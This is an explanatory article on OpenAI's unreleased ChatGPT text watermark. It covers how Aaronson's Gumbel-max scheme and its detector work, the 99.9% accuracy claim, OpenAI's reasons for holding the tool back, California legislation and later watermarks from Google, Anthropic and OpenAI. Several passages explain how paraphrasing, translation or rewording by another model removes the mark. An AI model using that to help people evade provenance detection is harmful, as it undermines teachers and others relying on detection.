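# OpenAI's Unreleased ChatGPT Text Watermark

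## What OpenAI built and what the Journal reported

On 4 August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had an unreleased, highly accurate way to mark and detect ChatGPT's text. The method, a text watermark, puts a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Readers cannot see the pattern, but a detector program with a secret key can find it. People at OpenAI had debated the tool for about two years. It had been ready for about one, and a source told the Journal that using it only required "pressing a button", according to BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024). textGrain, the text watermark that OpenAI announced for the European Union in October 2026, is a different, later design.

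Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* says the Journal relied on internal documents and people familiar with the matter. The story's best-known figure, that the watermark is 99.9% effective, comes from the documents. OpenAI confirmed that the tool exists. After the story ran, the company updated an older blog post to say that its teams "have developed a text watermarking method", a line TechSpot quoted.

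The detector would give users a score estimating how likely it is that ChatGPT wrote all or part of a document. Staff had discussed giving the detector directly to educators, or to outside companies that help schools and businesses find plagiarism and AI-written work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024). Wide access was risky because people who wanted to evade the detector could use it to work out the technique.

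News reports described the mechanism only as a slight change in how ChatGPT selects its words, which fits many schemes. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who went on leave to OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI safety, identified it more exactly. In his 2026 blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he recalls that he worked out a scheme in autumn 2022, that Hendrik Kirchner of OpenAI implemented and tested it, and that the company's leadership decided against deploying it. He refers readers to the Journal's story for more on that decision. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, also state that OpenAI had implemented the scheme internally, but they cite Aaronson, so the identification depends mainly on his account, though he was in a position to know. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's engineers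 altered the scheme between his prototype and the finished tool.

In an April 2023 interview on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, Aaronson described other ways OpenAI could find out whether ChatGPT had written something. The company could log everything ChatGPT writes and search the logs. But people edit what they copy, so the search would have to look for matching snippets, and a clever user could exploit it to learn what other people had been doing with ChatGPT. The company could also train a classifier to guess from style alone whether a machine wrote a text. Aaronson objected that a language model's purpose is to predict what a human would write, so classifiers ought to get worse as models get better. That prediction has not proved entirely right, and by 2026 he was sending colleagues who wanted to catch cheating students to a commercial classifier, Pangram. A watermark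 avoids both difficulties by putting the evidence into the text as the model writes it.

### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, so "Hello, world!" is four tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. OpenAI's models had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, Aaronson said in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022. The server then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Unless the temperature is zero, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

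Aaronson's scheme, which researchers call the Gumbel-max watermark after the probability distribution behind it, changes how each token is drawn but not the probabilities. It uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key but which anyone with the key can recompute exactly. For each candidate token, the function takes the key, the last few tokens of the text and the candidate, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. The program then raises each r to the power 1/p, where p is the candidate's probability, and picks the candidate with the largest result. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's prototype worked with sequences of five tokens, so r depended on the candidate and the four tokens before it.

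Suppose the model is about to write "large", with probability 0.7, or "big", with probability 0.3, and the key gives "large" an r of 0.5 and "big" an r of 0.8. The result for "large" is 0.5^(1/0.7), or about 0.37. The result for "big" is 0.8^(1/0.3), or about 0.48, so the model writes "big" even though it was the less likely word. Because the exponent is larger for less likely words, "big" needed an r above roughly 0.74 to beat "large" with its r of 0.5.

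Averaged over keys, each candidate still wins with exactly its own probability p, so "large" wins 70% of the time and "big" 30%, as in an ordinary random draw. Without the key, each r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that a candidate's r^(1/p) is below x is x^p. The other candidates' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the chance that all of their values are below x is x^(1−p). The probability density for this candidate to land at x while the others are below x is therefore p·x^(p−1) multiplied by x^(1−p), which equals p for every x. Adding this up over all x from 0 to 1 gives p.

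This is why Aaronson claims that the watermark doesn't reduce the quality of the text. Experiments on other models support his claim. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) tested models of three sizes on six standard benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. With r depending on one preceding token, the smallest model averaged 20.5 points both with and without the watermark, and the largest averaged 32.7 with it and 32.6 without.

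The guarantee holds only on average over keys. With one fixed key and no other source of randomness, the same prompt would produce the same answer every time. Aaronson suggested adding back some true randomness, which would weaken the mark. Fernandez and colleagues also found that when r depends on very few preceding tokens, models tend to repeat themselves, at worst making the text unusable. Using five tokens was a compromise. Longer sequences reduce repetition but make the mark more fragile, since changing one word disturbs every sequence that contains it.

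### How detection works

The detector recomputes r for every token, using the text and the key but not the prompt or the model. A human author chooses words without regard to the key, so in ordinary text the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In watermarked text they cluster near 1, because a high r made each token more likely to be chosen. Aaronson's score adds up ln(1/(1−r)) over the tokens, where ln is the natural logarithm, and this term grows steeply as r approaches 1. In the example above, "big" adds about 1.61 to the score, while "large" would have added 0.69.

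Ordinary text averages 1 per token. The average for watermarked text depends on how predictable each token was. When two tokens were equally likely, the chosen token's r is the larger of two random numbers, and the average contribution is 1 + 1/2, or 1.5. Over 400 such choices, a watermarked text scores about 600 and an ordinary one about 400, with a standard deviation of about 20, so the gap is ten standard deviations. In theory, a detector with a threshold of 500 would wrongly flag about two in a million ordinary texts (false positives). It would miss watermarked texts (false negatives) even less often.

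The scores of watermarked and ordinary text overlap more when the passage is shorter. Over 25 such choices, the expected scores are 37.5 for watermarked text and 25 for ordinary text, with a standard deviation of about 5. A threshold halfway between them would flag about one in nine ordinary passages as watermarked.

The signal depends on more than length, because a token carries a signal only where the model had a real choice. Aaronson's example is a sentence that begins "The ball rolls down the". The model is more than 99% confident that "hill" comes next, so it picks "hill" almost regardless of that word's r, and the r is nearly as random as in ordinary text. A list of the first 200 prime numbers leaves even less choice, perhaps only in the spacing. The table shows how fast the signal fades if every choice in a text is of the same kind.

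| Choice at each token | Average score per token | Tokens needed for a gap of five standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Four tokens equally likely | 2.08 | about 21 |
| Two tokens equally likely | 1.50 | 100 |
| One token at 99%, another at 1% | 1.05 | about 10,700 |
| One token certain | 1.00 | no length is enough |

Real text mixes all of these. The usual measure of how open the choices are is entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) gives a lower bound on the expected score of a watermarked text, which is the number of tokens plus about 0.645 times their total entropy, measured in nats. Aaronson's own theorem gives the number of tokens needed for detection, which grows with the inverse square of the average entropy but only with the logarithm of the accuracy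 required. Halving the average entropy therefore makes the required text four times as long, while going from one error in 100 to one in 10,000 doubles the length.

A better detector can work with somewhat less text. Li and colleagues showed that Aaronson's scoring rule is not the most efficient one for his watermark, and Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, proposed a rule that is provably close to the best possible under simplified assumptions about the text. But even a better detector can't find the watermark in text that the model had no freedom to vary because, as Lattimore notes, a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities undistorted is impossible without entropy.

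### What the 99.9% figure covers

According to the documents the Journal saw, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. BGR left out that condition and reported that the tool could detect 99.9% of ChatGPT's text. That is a much broader claim, and it cannot be true of this kind of watermark for a two-line answer or a list of primes. The text also had to be new because the pattern exists only in what ChatGPT writes with the watermark switched on. The detector could not recognise essays written before then, or text from another company's model.

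It is also unclear what the 99.9% measures. The most natural reading is that the detector caught 999 of every 1,000 watermarked texts, which would leave the false positive rate unknown. But the figure may instead be a level of confidence, which is how Aaronson used it in a talk in October 2025. *Theory and AI Alignment* describes someone with the key concluding that a document came from ChatGPT "with >99.9% confidence". If that means a false positive rate just under 0.1%, the detector could still flag almost one ordinary text in a thousand. OpenAI never published the test set, the false positive rate or the algorithm, any of which would help settle this.

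Tests of the same type of watermark elsewhere suggest how much the detection rate depends on these details. Fernandez and colleagues set their detector to allow one false positive in 100,000 and ran it on answers to 1,000 prompts from Guanaco-7B, a small open chatbot. With r depending on one preceding token, the detector caught 66% of the answers at a temperature of 1. At 0.8, where the model's choices are more predictable, it caught 35%. These rates may not apply to OpenAI's tool, which marked a different model's text and may have been tested on longer passages with a looser threshold. Still, readers can learn little from "99.9% effective" without knowing the passage length and the threshold.

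Developers need to measure the false positive rate as well as calculate it. The same researchers ran each detector a million times on unwatermarked Wikipedia text, in passages of 256 tokens, and got far more false positives than the theory predicted. This was partly because a standard statistical approximation breaks down on short or repetitive passages, and partly because of the repetition itself. A bulleted list, for instance, can repeat the same run of tokens, each time with the same r, and if that r is high the detector counts the same coincidence many times. Once the researchers used an exact test and counted each run only once, the measured rate matched the theoretical one almost perfectly. A very low false positive rate is therefore achievable, but a developer who relied on the textbook formula would have overestimated the detector's reliability. It is not known which method OpenAI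 used.

### From prototype to deadlock, 2022 to 2024

In mid-November 2022, five months into his time at OpenAI, Aaronson told a student audience in Austin that Kirchner had built a working prototype, and that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. He hoped OpenAI would roll the watermark out with future GPT models, and he promised details soon. OpenAI has not released the watermark, and Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme. He later explained that by the time he sat down to write one, the field had absorbed the idea and moved on.

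ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and within weeks schools were blocking it. On 31 January 2023, OpenAI offered them an AI-text classifier, a separate tool from the watermark, which sorted any passage into one of five grades from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. O'Brien and Gecker (2023) reported the launch in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, told them that the classifier would sometimes be wrong, that nobody should rely on it alone, and that OpenAI did not fundamentally know what kind of pattern it picked up. In OpenAI's own test, it had caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

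Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reported that OpenAI took its public classifier offline in July 2023, after about six months, citing its "low rate of accuracy". If the Journal's timing is right, the watermark, which worked according to OpenAI's internal figures, became ready at around the same time.

By then OpenAI had also surveyed its users about the idea, in April 2023, and the argument over release continued for another year. The last internal discussion the Journal covered took place in early June 2024. According to The Decoder, which does not name who took which side, it ended with a decision to evaluate less controversial alternatives. OpenAI also wanted an internal plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation on the subject, and thought that not having one could hurt its "credibility as responsible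 actors". When the Journal published its story two months later, OpenAI had neither released the watermark nor abandoned it.

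## OpenAI's reasons for holding the tool back

The documents the Journal saw include a concern that people might use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. OpenAI left this out of its public explanation in August 2024, and wrote instead about evasion, false positives and people who use AI to help them write in English. The public and internal reasons are compatible, and some reinforce each other.

### The two surveys

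In April 2023 OpenAI commissioned a survey of people worldwide, who favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. That month it also surveyed ChatGPT users, and 69% expected cheating detection technology to lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a competitor had none. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes the Journal's passage on both surveys in *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (2024).

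Some retellings changed these findings. BGR opened by saying that about a third of users would stop using ChatGPT, although the same article gives the correct figure further down. Those users had said they would use it less, and the question supposed that a competitor had no watermark. The Decoder left out that condition when it reported that nearly a third of users would be put off by a detector. Other retellings said the Journal had commissioned the worldwide survey, when it had only reported what it found in OpenAI's documents.

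The two results don't necessarily conflict. People answering the worldwide survey could picture the detector checking other people's essays and articles, whereas ChatGPT users had reason to think about their own. Neither result is precise. It is not known how much less the 30% would have used ChatGPT, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. The 69% were also answering a question about detection technology in general, at a time when OpenAI's public detector was its error-prone classifier. Their answer suggests how much users would have distrusted a watermark at launch, but not how often it would have been wrong.

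OpenAI also mentioned a 2023 poll in *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), a case study it wrote for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that sets guidelines for AI companies. The poll covered 18,000 people in nine countries and was about disclosure and detection of AI-generated content in several media. It is probably the worldwide survey, though OpenAI did not say so.

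### The cost of going first

Willison thought watermarking might make sense if ChatGPT were the only tool of its kind. But by 2024 several companies offered highly capable models, so anyone determined to cheat could choose one without a watermark. A company that watermarked its text would put itself at a disadvantage without stopping the cheating.

A watermark used only by OpenAI would also be less useful to a teacher than its accuracy suggests. A negative result would mean that an essay probably did not come straight from ChatGPT, but another company's model could still have written it. Results would become more informative as more companies watermarked their models' text, so the first company to do so would accept the drawbacks when the benefit was smallest.

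*Watermarking is a No-Go*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, made a similar argument before the Journal's story. If search engines ranked AI-written text lower, marketers would want text that search engines could not identify as AI-written. Students using AI without permission would also want text that could not be identified. The writer doubted that a national law would help, because providers in other countries could ignore it, and argued that only a company with a near-monopoly could add a watermark without risking much of its market.

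Researchers have since described the same problem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list competition first among four barriers to adoption. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) adds that whoever pays for a watermark may not benefit from it. Schools and publishers would have gained most from OpenAI's detector, while OpenAI would have risked losing customers. Aaronson said in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that "every company is leery of doing this unilaterally," and he later recalled this as the main worry of OpenAI's leadership.

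This is a strong argument against going first, but it would be much weaker if OpenAI's main competitors had to add watermarks at the same time. It also applies more to people determined enough to change tools than to a student who uses whatever is already open in the browser.

### Accurate but easy to remove

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Journal that the watermark was "technically promising" but had "important risks we're weighing while we research alternatives". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the spokesperson defended the company's "deliberate approach" as necessary given the complexities and the likely effect on "the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI". The statement did not specify that effect.

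OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), a May post updated on 4 August, said the company had prioritized audio and images because people widely considered them a greater risk at that stage of its models' capabilities. The voluntary White House commitments that OpenAI signed in July 2023 had a similar emphasis, since the one on provenance covered audio and visual content but not text. By May 2024 the company was attaching signed metadata to images from its DALL·E 3 model. These priorities explain why OpenAI might have worked on text last, but not why it held back a text tool that had been ready for about a year.

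OpenAI wrote that the watermark had been highly accurate and "even effective against localized tampering, such as paraphrasing". If the finished tool kept the prototype's five-token sequences, small edits would do limited damage, because changing one token would disturb only the r of that token and of the next four. In the earlier example of a 400-token text in which every choice was between two equally likely tokens, 20 scattered changes would disturb at most 100 tokens. The expected score would fall from 600 to 550 at worst, still above the threshold of 500.

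Translating the text, or having another model reword it, replaces nearly all of the original sequences, and the score falls back towards the 400 expected of ordinary text. OpenAI conceded that such wholesale changes make it trivial for bad actors to get around the watermark. The two kinds of change overlap, since a thorough paraphrase is also a rewording.

The digital rights group EFF argues that some amount of rewording is likely to defeat any watermark based on word choice, and that a less sophisticated model than the one that wrote the text could do the rewording. This strengthens the competitive argument. Willison assumed that cheats could turn to another highly capable model, but a weaker one without a watermark might be enough to reword ChatGPT's text.

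A public detector would make evasion even easier, because people could check whether their edits had worked. Aaronson told Axios that the simplest option would have been a web page where users paste in text, but that OpenAI had been wary of this from the beginning because attackers could use the page too. However, Liu and colleagues point out that giving a detector only to schools or selected partners requires a company to build and run a system to control access, and invites complaints about fairness, transparency and competition law.

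OpenAI had already explained in the Partnership on AI case study why ease of removal mattered so much. Writing about images, the company argued that a tool that was inaccurate or easy to evade would serve none of its broader goals. It saw a significant risk that policymakers, journalists and consumers would trust such a tool too much. It preferred to move cautiously until a method's benefits were "significantly greater than the risk of over-confidence", and admitted that it did not know how it would recognise that point. The blog update refers readers to this case study for more on text, but the case study's only detail about text watermarking is that OpenAI hired a researcher to work on it in 2022.

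### People who use AI to write in English

OpenAI also wrote that, according to its research, the watermark could affect some groups more than others. For example, it said the watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers' use of AI as a writing tool. The post does not include the research, its method or the size of any effect.

The harm OpenAI described can arise even when the detector is right. ChatGPT produced the wording, but a person supplied the ideas and perhaps a full draft, and a teacher or employer who sees the detector's result treats the work as cheating. This differs from a false accusation. A classifier may mistake a non-native speaker's own writing for a machine's, but a watermark detector has no obvious reason to do so, because the secret key doesn't depend on anyone's writing style.

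Liu and colleagues likewise object that labelling a text "AI-generated" ignores the work that went into the prompt and the later editing, which is unfair to non-native speakers who use a model to refine their language. They suggest a watermark that carries more information than a yes or no, and could in principle record that the model was correcting someone's draft.

The concern became concrete in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced a watermark for its Claude models. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reported that the watermark marks even text that Claude has only proofread, which the EU's AI Act exempts from its marking requirement. With a scheme like OpenAI's, light proofreading should leave a weak signal, since the model mostly copies the existing words and chooses few of its own. A full rewrite into fluent English would leave a much stronger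 signal, and people who are less confident in English have more reason to ask for such a rewrite.

The watermark is easy to remove, which adds to the unfairness. People who intend to deceive have a reason to remove it, while someone who used ChatGPT to tidy up a letter may never think to. If enough deceivers remove it, a large share of the people whose text the detector flags will have had nothing to hide.

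### False positives at scale

OpenAI wrote that the watermark had a low false positive rate, but that applying it to large volumes of text would still produce a large number of false positives. It did not give the rate. At a hypothetical rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag 1,000 out of a million human-written essays. The chance of wrongly flagging any one essay stays the same however many are checked. Inquirer Tech's *ChatGPT writing detector ready, waiting for release date* (2024) misread the argument as meaning that this chance rises with the volume of text.

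A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know how likely the flag is to be wrong, which also depends on how many watermarked essays there are. The table uses the same assumed rate of 0.1% and the same million human-written essays, along with an assumed 90% detection rate for watermarked essays.

| Watermarked essays | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 1,000 | about 1% |
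| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | about 53% |

When cheats remove the watermark or move to another model, there are fewer correct flags but just as many wrong ones. A flag is therefore weaker evidence against any one student, even though the false positive rate has not changed. An honest student's chance of being wrongly flagged at least once also grows with each essay checked, reaching about 4% after 40 essays if errors are independent.

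OpenAI could have reduced these numbers with a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of one in 100,000, a million human-written essays would produce about ten wrong flags. Under Aaronson's theorem, cutting the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 takes only about two-thirds more text. The large number of essays is therefore a better reason to set a strict threshold and a minimum length than to withhold the tool. False positives have nevertheless remained a concern at OpenAI. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company tested textGrain, its later watermark, at a target false positive rate of 1% and kept the detector off the public web partly because of them.

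The harm also depends on what people do when text is flagged. OpenAI told the Partnership on AI that it had withdrawn its text classifier partly because it worried that people were relying on it for consequential decisions despite its clearly stated limitations. A more accurate detector might encourage more reliance. But OpenAI was willing to accept some errors when it could choose the users. In May 2024 it invited research labs and journalism non-profits to apply for access to an image classifier that, by OpenAI's own figures, wrongly flagged up to about 0.5% of images not made with AI.

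### Signed metadata as an alternative

OpenAI described metadata, which is information attached to a piece of content but separate from it, in more detail than any other alternative. OpenAI would use a private key to produce a digital signature for a text, and anyone with the matching public key could check that the signature was genuine. An essay that a person wrote without ChatGPT would have no such signature, which is why OpenAI wrote that metadata has no false positives. It expected this advantage to matter more as the amount of AI-generated text grew.

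But OpenAI did not explain how the metadata would stay with the text. When someone copies an answer from ChatGPT into an essay, the signature normally isn't copied with it. Even if it were, it would match only the exact text that OpenAI had signed, so changing one word would invalidate it. Editing software could record the change and sign the new version, as ChatGPT does when users edit DALL·E images, but every program that handled the text would have to do this.

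OpenAI knew about this weakness from its work on images. In the Partnership on AI case study, it described current metadata methods as "easily evaded, even by unsophisticated actors", since a screenshot can remove the information. Two years later, OpenAI warned again in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) that metadata can disappear when people upload, download or convert a file. Text is harder to protect than images because people can move it without a file.

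Metadata would therefore avoid false positives but produce many more false negatives. It could work well for a publisher that wants to show how it produced an article, but it would do little to catch a student who pastes an answer into an essay. OpenAI objects that the watermark is too easy to remove, but metadata is weaker by that standard, because a watermark survives copying and light editing.

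In August 2024 OpenAI said it was too early to judge how well text metadata would work. A 2026 OpenAI help page still listed provenance signals only for images and audio, with text as a goal. That October the company announced a watermark as its method for text, but cautioned in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that text watermarking and detection were still "early technologies with significant limitations".

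## The case for releasing it

People who wanted OpenAI to release the watermark generally accepted that a determined user could remove it, but they disagreed with the company about how much that mattered.

### Catching casual misuse

Removing a watermark takes little work, but many people who misuse ChatGPT may not bother. Siddarth Srinivasan, writing for Brookings, a think tank in Washington, argued in January 2024 that watermarks should aim to make evasion harder, so that detectors can identify most AI-generated content. He expected them to help mainly with popular models and to be of limited use when the stakes are high.

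Aaronson admits that the watermark is easy to remove, but he recommends a 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good*, which argues that watermarks still do more good than harm.

Suppose 100 students hand in essays that ChatGPT wrote. Seventy make only light edits, and 30 have another program reword the whole essay. A detector that catches 90% of the lightly edited essays and none of the others would still find 63. The argument depends on the assumed 70, which would probably fall after a release as students learned to remove the watermark. An early version of AB 3211, a California bill on marking AI-generated content, would have banned tools designed to remove watermarks. That might have slowed the decline, but students could still have used ordinary translation programs, which have other uses.

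The argument for release is stronger for homework than for organised disinformation, since people running a campaign have the time and motive to remove the mark. Srinivasan's warning about high stakes also applies in schools, where a detector's result might be a good reason for a teacher to talk to a student but a poor basis for expelling one.

### What teachers had instead

Devin Page, a technology specialist with the public schools of Calvert County, Maryland, said in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) that educators were coming to see that blocking ChatGPT was not the answer. He thought districts like his would eventually unblock it, especially once OpenAI's detection service was in place. OpenAI withdrew that service, its AI-text classifier, about six months later without offering schools a replacement.

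Page's comment also suggests a commercial reason to release the watermark. OpenAI surveyed existing users about whether they would use ChatGPT less, but some schools might have allowed ChatGPT if they had a reliable way to detect its text. Any estimate of the watermark's effect on OpenAI's business should include those possible gains.

Without a detector from OpenAI, teachers had to use other companies' classifiers. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, told California lawmakers that one of the largest, Content at Scale, had rated sections of the United States Constitution as highly likely to be AI-generated. It explained that classifiers rely on features such as predictable wording and repetition, which are also common in poor human writing. The group considered classifiers "simply not accurate enough to be relied on as evidence of anything".

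The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis of another California bill, quotes this letter but describes detection as more promising when companies look only for their own systems' output, because they know exactly what mark they added. A watermark detector should score the Constitution like any other unwatermarked text, no matter how predictable its wording is.

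Aaronson wrote in 2026 that his academic colleagues had been "begging" him for a way to catch cheating students. By then he could recommend Pangram, so the lack of a watermark was probably a bigger problem for teachers in 2023 and 2024.

### Public support and commercial cost

The public seemed to want detection. People in OpenAI's worldwide survey favoured a detection tool by four to one, and California's Assembly passed AB 3211 by 62 votes to none while the bill still covered text. But the survey asked about detection tools in general, and the bill also dealt with deepfakes and cameras, so neither result necessarily shows support for text watermarks.

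The Columbia Journalism Review highlighted the Journal's description of OpenAI employees as torn between the company's stated commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users. The case for release is that such a commitment means little if the company drops it whenever it might lose customers. In July 2023, a year before the Journal's story, OpenAI and other companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. James Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, raised a similar doubt about such pledges in general, warning in The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023) that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge to act responsibly".

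OpenAI could also have been more open without releasing the tool. Its post on content provenance, as first published in May 2024, described its audio watermark and image classifier but not the text watermark, which by the Journal's timing had been ready for about nine months. Publishing the error rates and test method would have let outside researchers assess the tool and helped evaders much less than a public detector would.

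How much the public would have gained from the watermark depends on how many of the people misusing ChatGPT would have moved to a model without one. If many had moved, OpenAI would have lost customers and teachers would have caught few of them. If most had stayed, teachers could have caught more of them, and OpenAI would have lost few customers. The survey doesn't show which was more likely, because it did not separate people who were misusing ChatGPT from those who disliked the idea of a watermark.

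### Aaronson's account of the decision

Aaronson, who had worked on the project at OpenAI, wrote in August 2026 that the company's leadership had decided against the watermark, "worried mostly about risks to the product". He said customers might dislike the idea and switch to a competing model without a watermark. OpenAI had surveyed users about this possibility, which supports his account.

OpenAI gave no commercial reason in its August 2024 blog update. It said that making provenance work will "require collective action", but its example was platforms and others preserving metadata, not competitors jointly adding watermarks.

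If Aaronson is right, OpenAI left its main reason out of its public explanation. That is a fair criticism of its openness, but it doesn't show that the company invented the other reasons. Aaronson said "mostly," so he didn't rule them out. He was also an advocate of the watermark, recalling other people's reasoning some time after the event. The leadership's reasons could have changed over the roughly two years of debate.

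A commercial motive does not make the technical objections false. Aaronson agrees with OpenAI that the watermark is easy to remove, but disagrees about whether it was still worth using. The commercial and ethical concerns also overlap. Some customers might have left because they feared a false accusation or expected others to look down on them for using AI. Losing them would have hurt OpenAI's business, but their fears could still have been reasonable.

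### The White House commitment

Some press coverage suggested that OpenAI had also broken a promise. The Columbia Journalism Review contrasted the unreleased tool with a pledge to ensure that "users know when content is AI generated, such as a watermarking system". That wording does not specify a medium, but Silicon UK's *AI Firms Agree Safeguards, Including Watermarks For AI Content* said the watermarks would cover text.

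The commitment itself was narrower, covering audio and visual content. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to give users a way "to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated", through "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". Their promise to develop tools for checking whether a particular piece of content came from their systems was part of the same commitment. An official who briefed reporters at the time likewise said that the watermarking pledge "applies to audio and visual content".

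Withholding a text watermark therefore did not break the commitment. Critics can still argue that it went against the commitment's purpose, because the same official said the goal was to make it easy for people to tell when online content was created by AI, which would include essays and product reviews. But this is an argument that OpenAI should have promised more, and even the document's introductory passage on trust mentions only audio and visual content.

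### Making every company do it

The competitive argument against release depends on OpenAI acting alone. If its main competitors also added watermarks, customers who disliked watermarks would have less reason to leave. But a voluntary agreement would be fragile, because any one company could gain customers by dropping its watermark. A law with large enough penalties would remove that incentive.

A law requiring watermarks could prevent most of OpenAI's loss of users to rivals without covering every model, because only a few large companies ran chatbots that could compete with ChatGPT. It would do much less to prevent evasion, since people could still use small open models to reword the text. Some people might also use chatbots less if all of them had watermarks.

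Aaronson had hoped that California would pass a law of this kind. The June 2024 version of AB 3211 (California Legislature, *California Digital Content Provenance Standards*, 2024) would have required companies to put a hidden watermark in AI-generated text as well as in images, audio and video. It listed "academic dishonesty" among the harms of unlabelled content and required each company to offer the public a free detector. The maximum penalty was $1 million or 5% of annual global revenue, whichever was greater.

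Technology trade groups objected to the bill. TechNet's *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024) urged lawmakers to vote against the April version. It claimed that "there isn't a program that can watermark text" and asked them to exclude text from the bill's requirements. OpenAI had joined TechNet in January 2024, and according to the Journal's timeline, it already had such a program.

The contradiction doesn't prove that OpenAI misled lawmakers. The words were TechNet's, and it is not known whether OpenAI approved them. The alert also said that member companies were still reviewing the bill. The bill also required more than OpenAI's tool is known to have done. It called for a watermark that identified the company, the model version and the time of creation, with looser requirements for short samples. OpenAI's detector only estimated how likely it was that ChatGPT had written a text.

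By 23 August the California Legislature had removed text from the bill's definition of synthetic content and replaced "academic dishonesty" with "defamation" in the list of harms. The new version also let companies restrict access to their detectors to protect the watermark, which would have addressed one of OpenAI's concerns about a public text detector. The maximum penalty had fallen to $100,000 for each intentional or grossly negligent violation.

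OpenAI supported the bill after these changes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter to the bill's author, Buffy Wicks, that new technology and standards could help people avoid confusing human-made content with "photorealistic AI-generated content" (Tong, *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*, 26 August 2024).

The letter shows that OpenAI would accept a binding rule for images, but not whether it would have accepted one for text, which the bill no longer covered. It is easy to misread as support for watermarking ChatGPT's text because it came three weeks after the Journal's story. OpenAI was already attaching provenance information to its images, and the law would have made its competitors do something similar. The bill never became law because the Senate moved it to the inactive file on 31 August.

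California did pass the other bill, SB 942, which the Assembly committee had analyzed. An early version required large AI companies to offer a public detector that covered text, but it did not require a hidden mark in text. The final law dropped text from the detector requirement. Jones Day's *California Enacts AI Transparency Law Requiring Disclosures for AI Content* (2024) dates its adoption to 19 September 2024. The law is now in force. According to TechInformed, it applies to companies whose systems generate text, but they only have to mark images, video and audio.

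Aaronson wrote that California had exempted text "for some reason". The Assembly committee had explained in June 2024 that putting disclosures into text was "not yet feasible at scale". The public did not yet know that OpenAI had a finished text watermark. Lawmakers might still have exempted text if they had known, since the watermark was easy to remove and weak in short passages. But OpenAI's silence deprived them of evidence about whether text disclosures were feasible. A binding European Union rule eventually led OpenAI to announce a text watermark.

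## What later text watermarks show about the disagreement

When OpenAI and its critics disagreed in 2024, there was little public evidence on how text watermarks worked in everyday use. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since adopted or announced text watermarks. None of these is the tool the Journal described, but they can be used to partly test several of the predictions made in 2024.

### Three watermarks and a European law

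Google DeepMind published its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in October 2024 and uses it in Gemini. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's competing watermark, describes SynthID-Text as a tournament. The model draws several candidate tokens according to its usual probabilities, and keyed random numbers decide which one wins.

In the earlier choice between "large" at 70% and "big" at 30%, with only two candidates and one round, both candidates are "large" 49% of the time and both are "big" 9% of the time. The key therefore matters only in the remaining 42%. Averaged over keys, each word wins half of those contests, so "big" wins 9% plus 21%, or 30%, the same as without a watermark.

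Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude in August 2026. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text and traces this family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. The watermark applies worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it to one region.

OpenAI followed on 5 October with textGrain, a watermark it planned to turn on by default for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Customers who use OpenAI's models through its API can turn it on for some models anywhere in the world. Rijo reports that nothing changes by default outside the EU.

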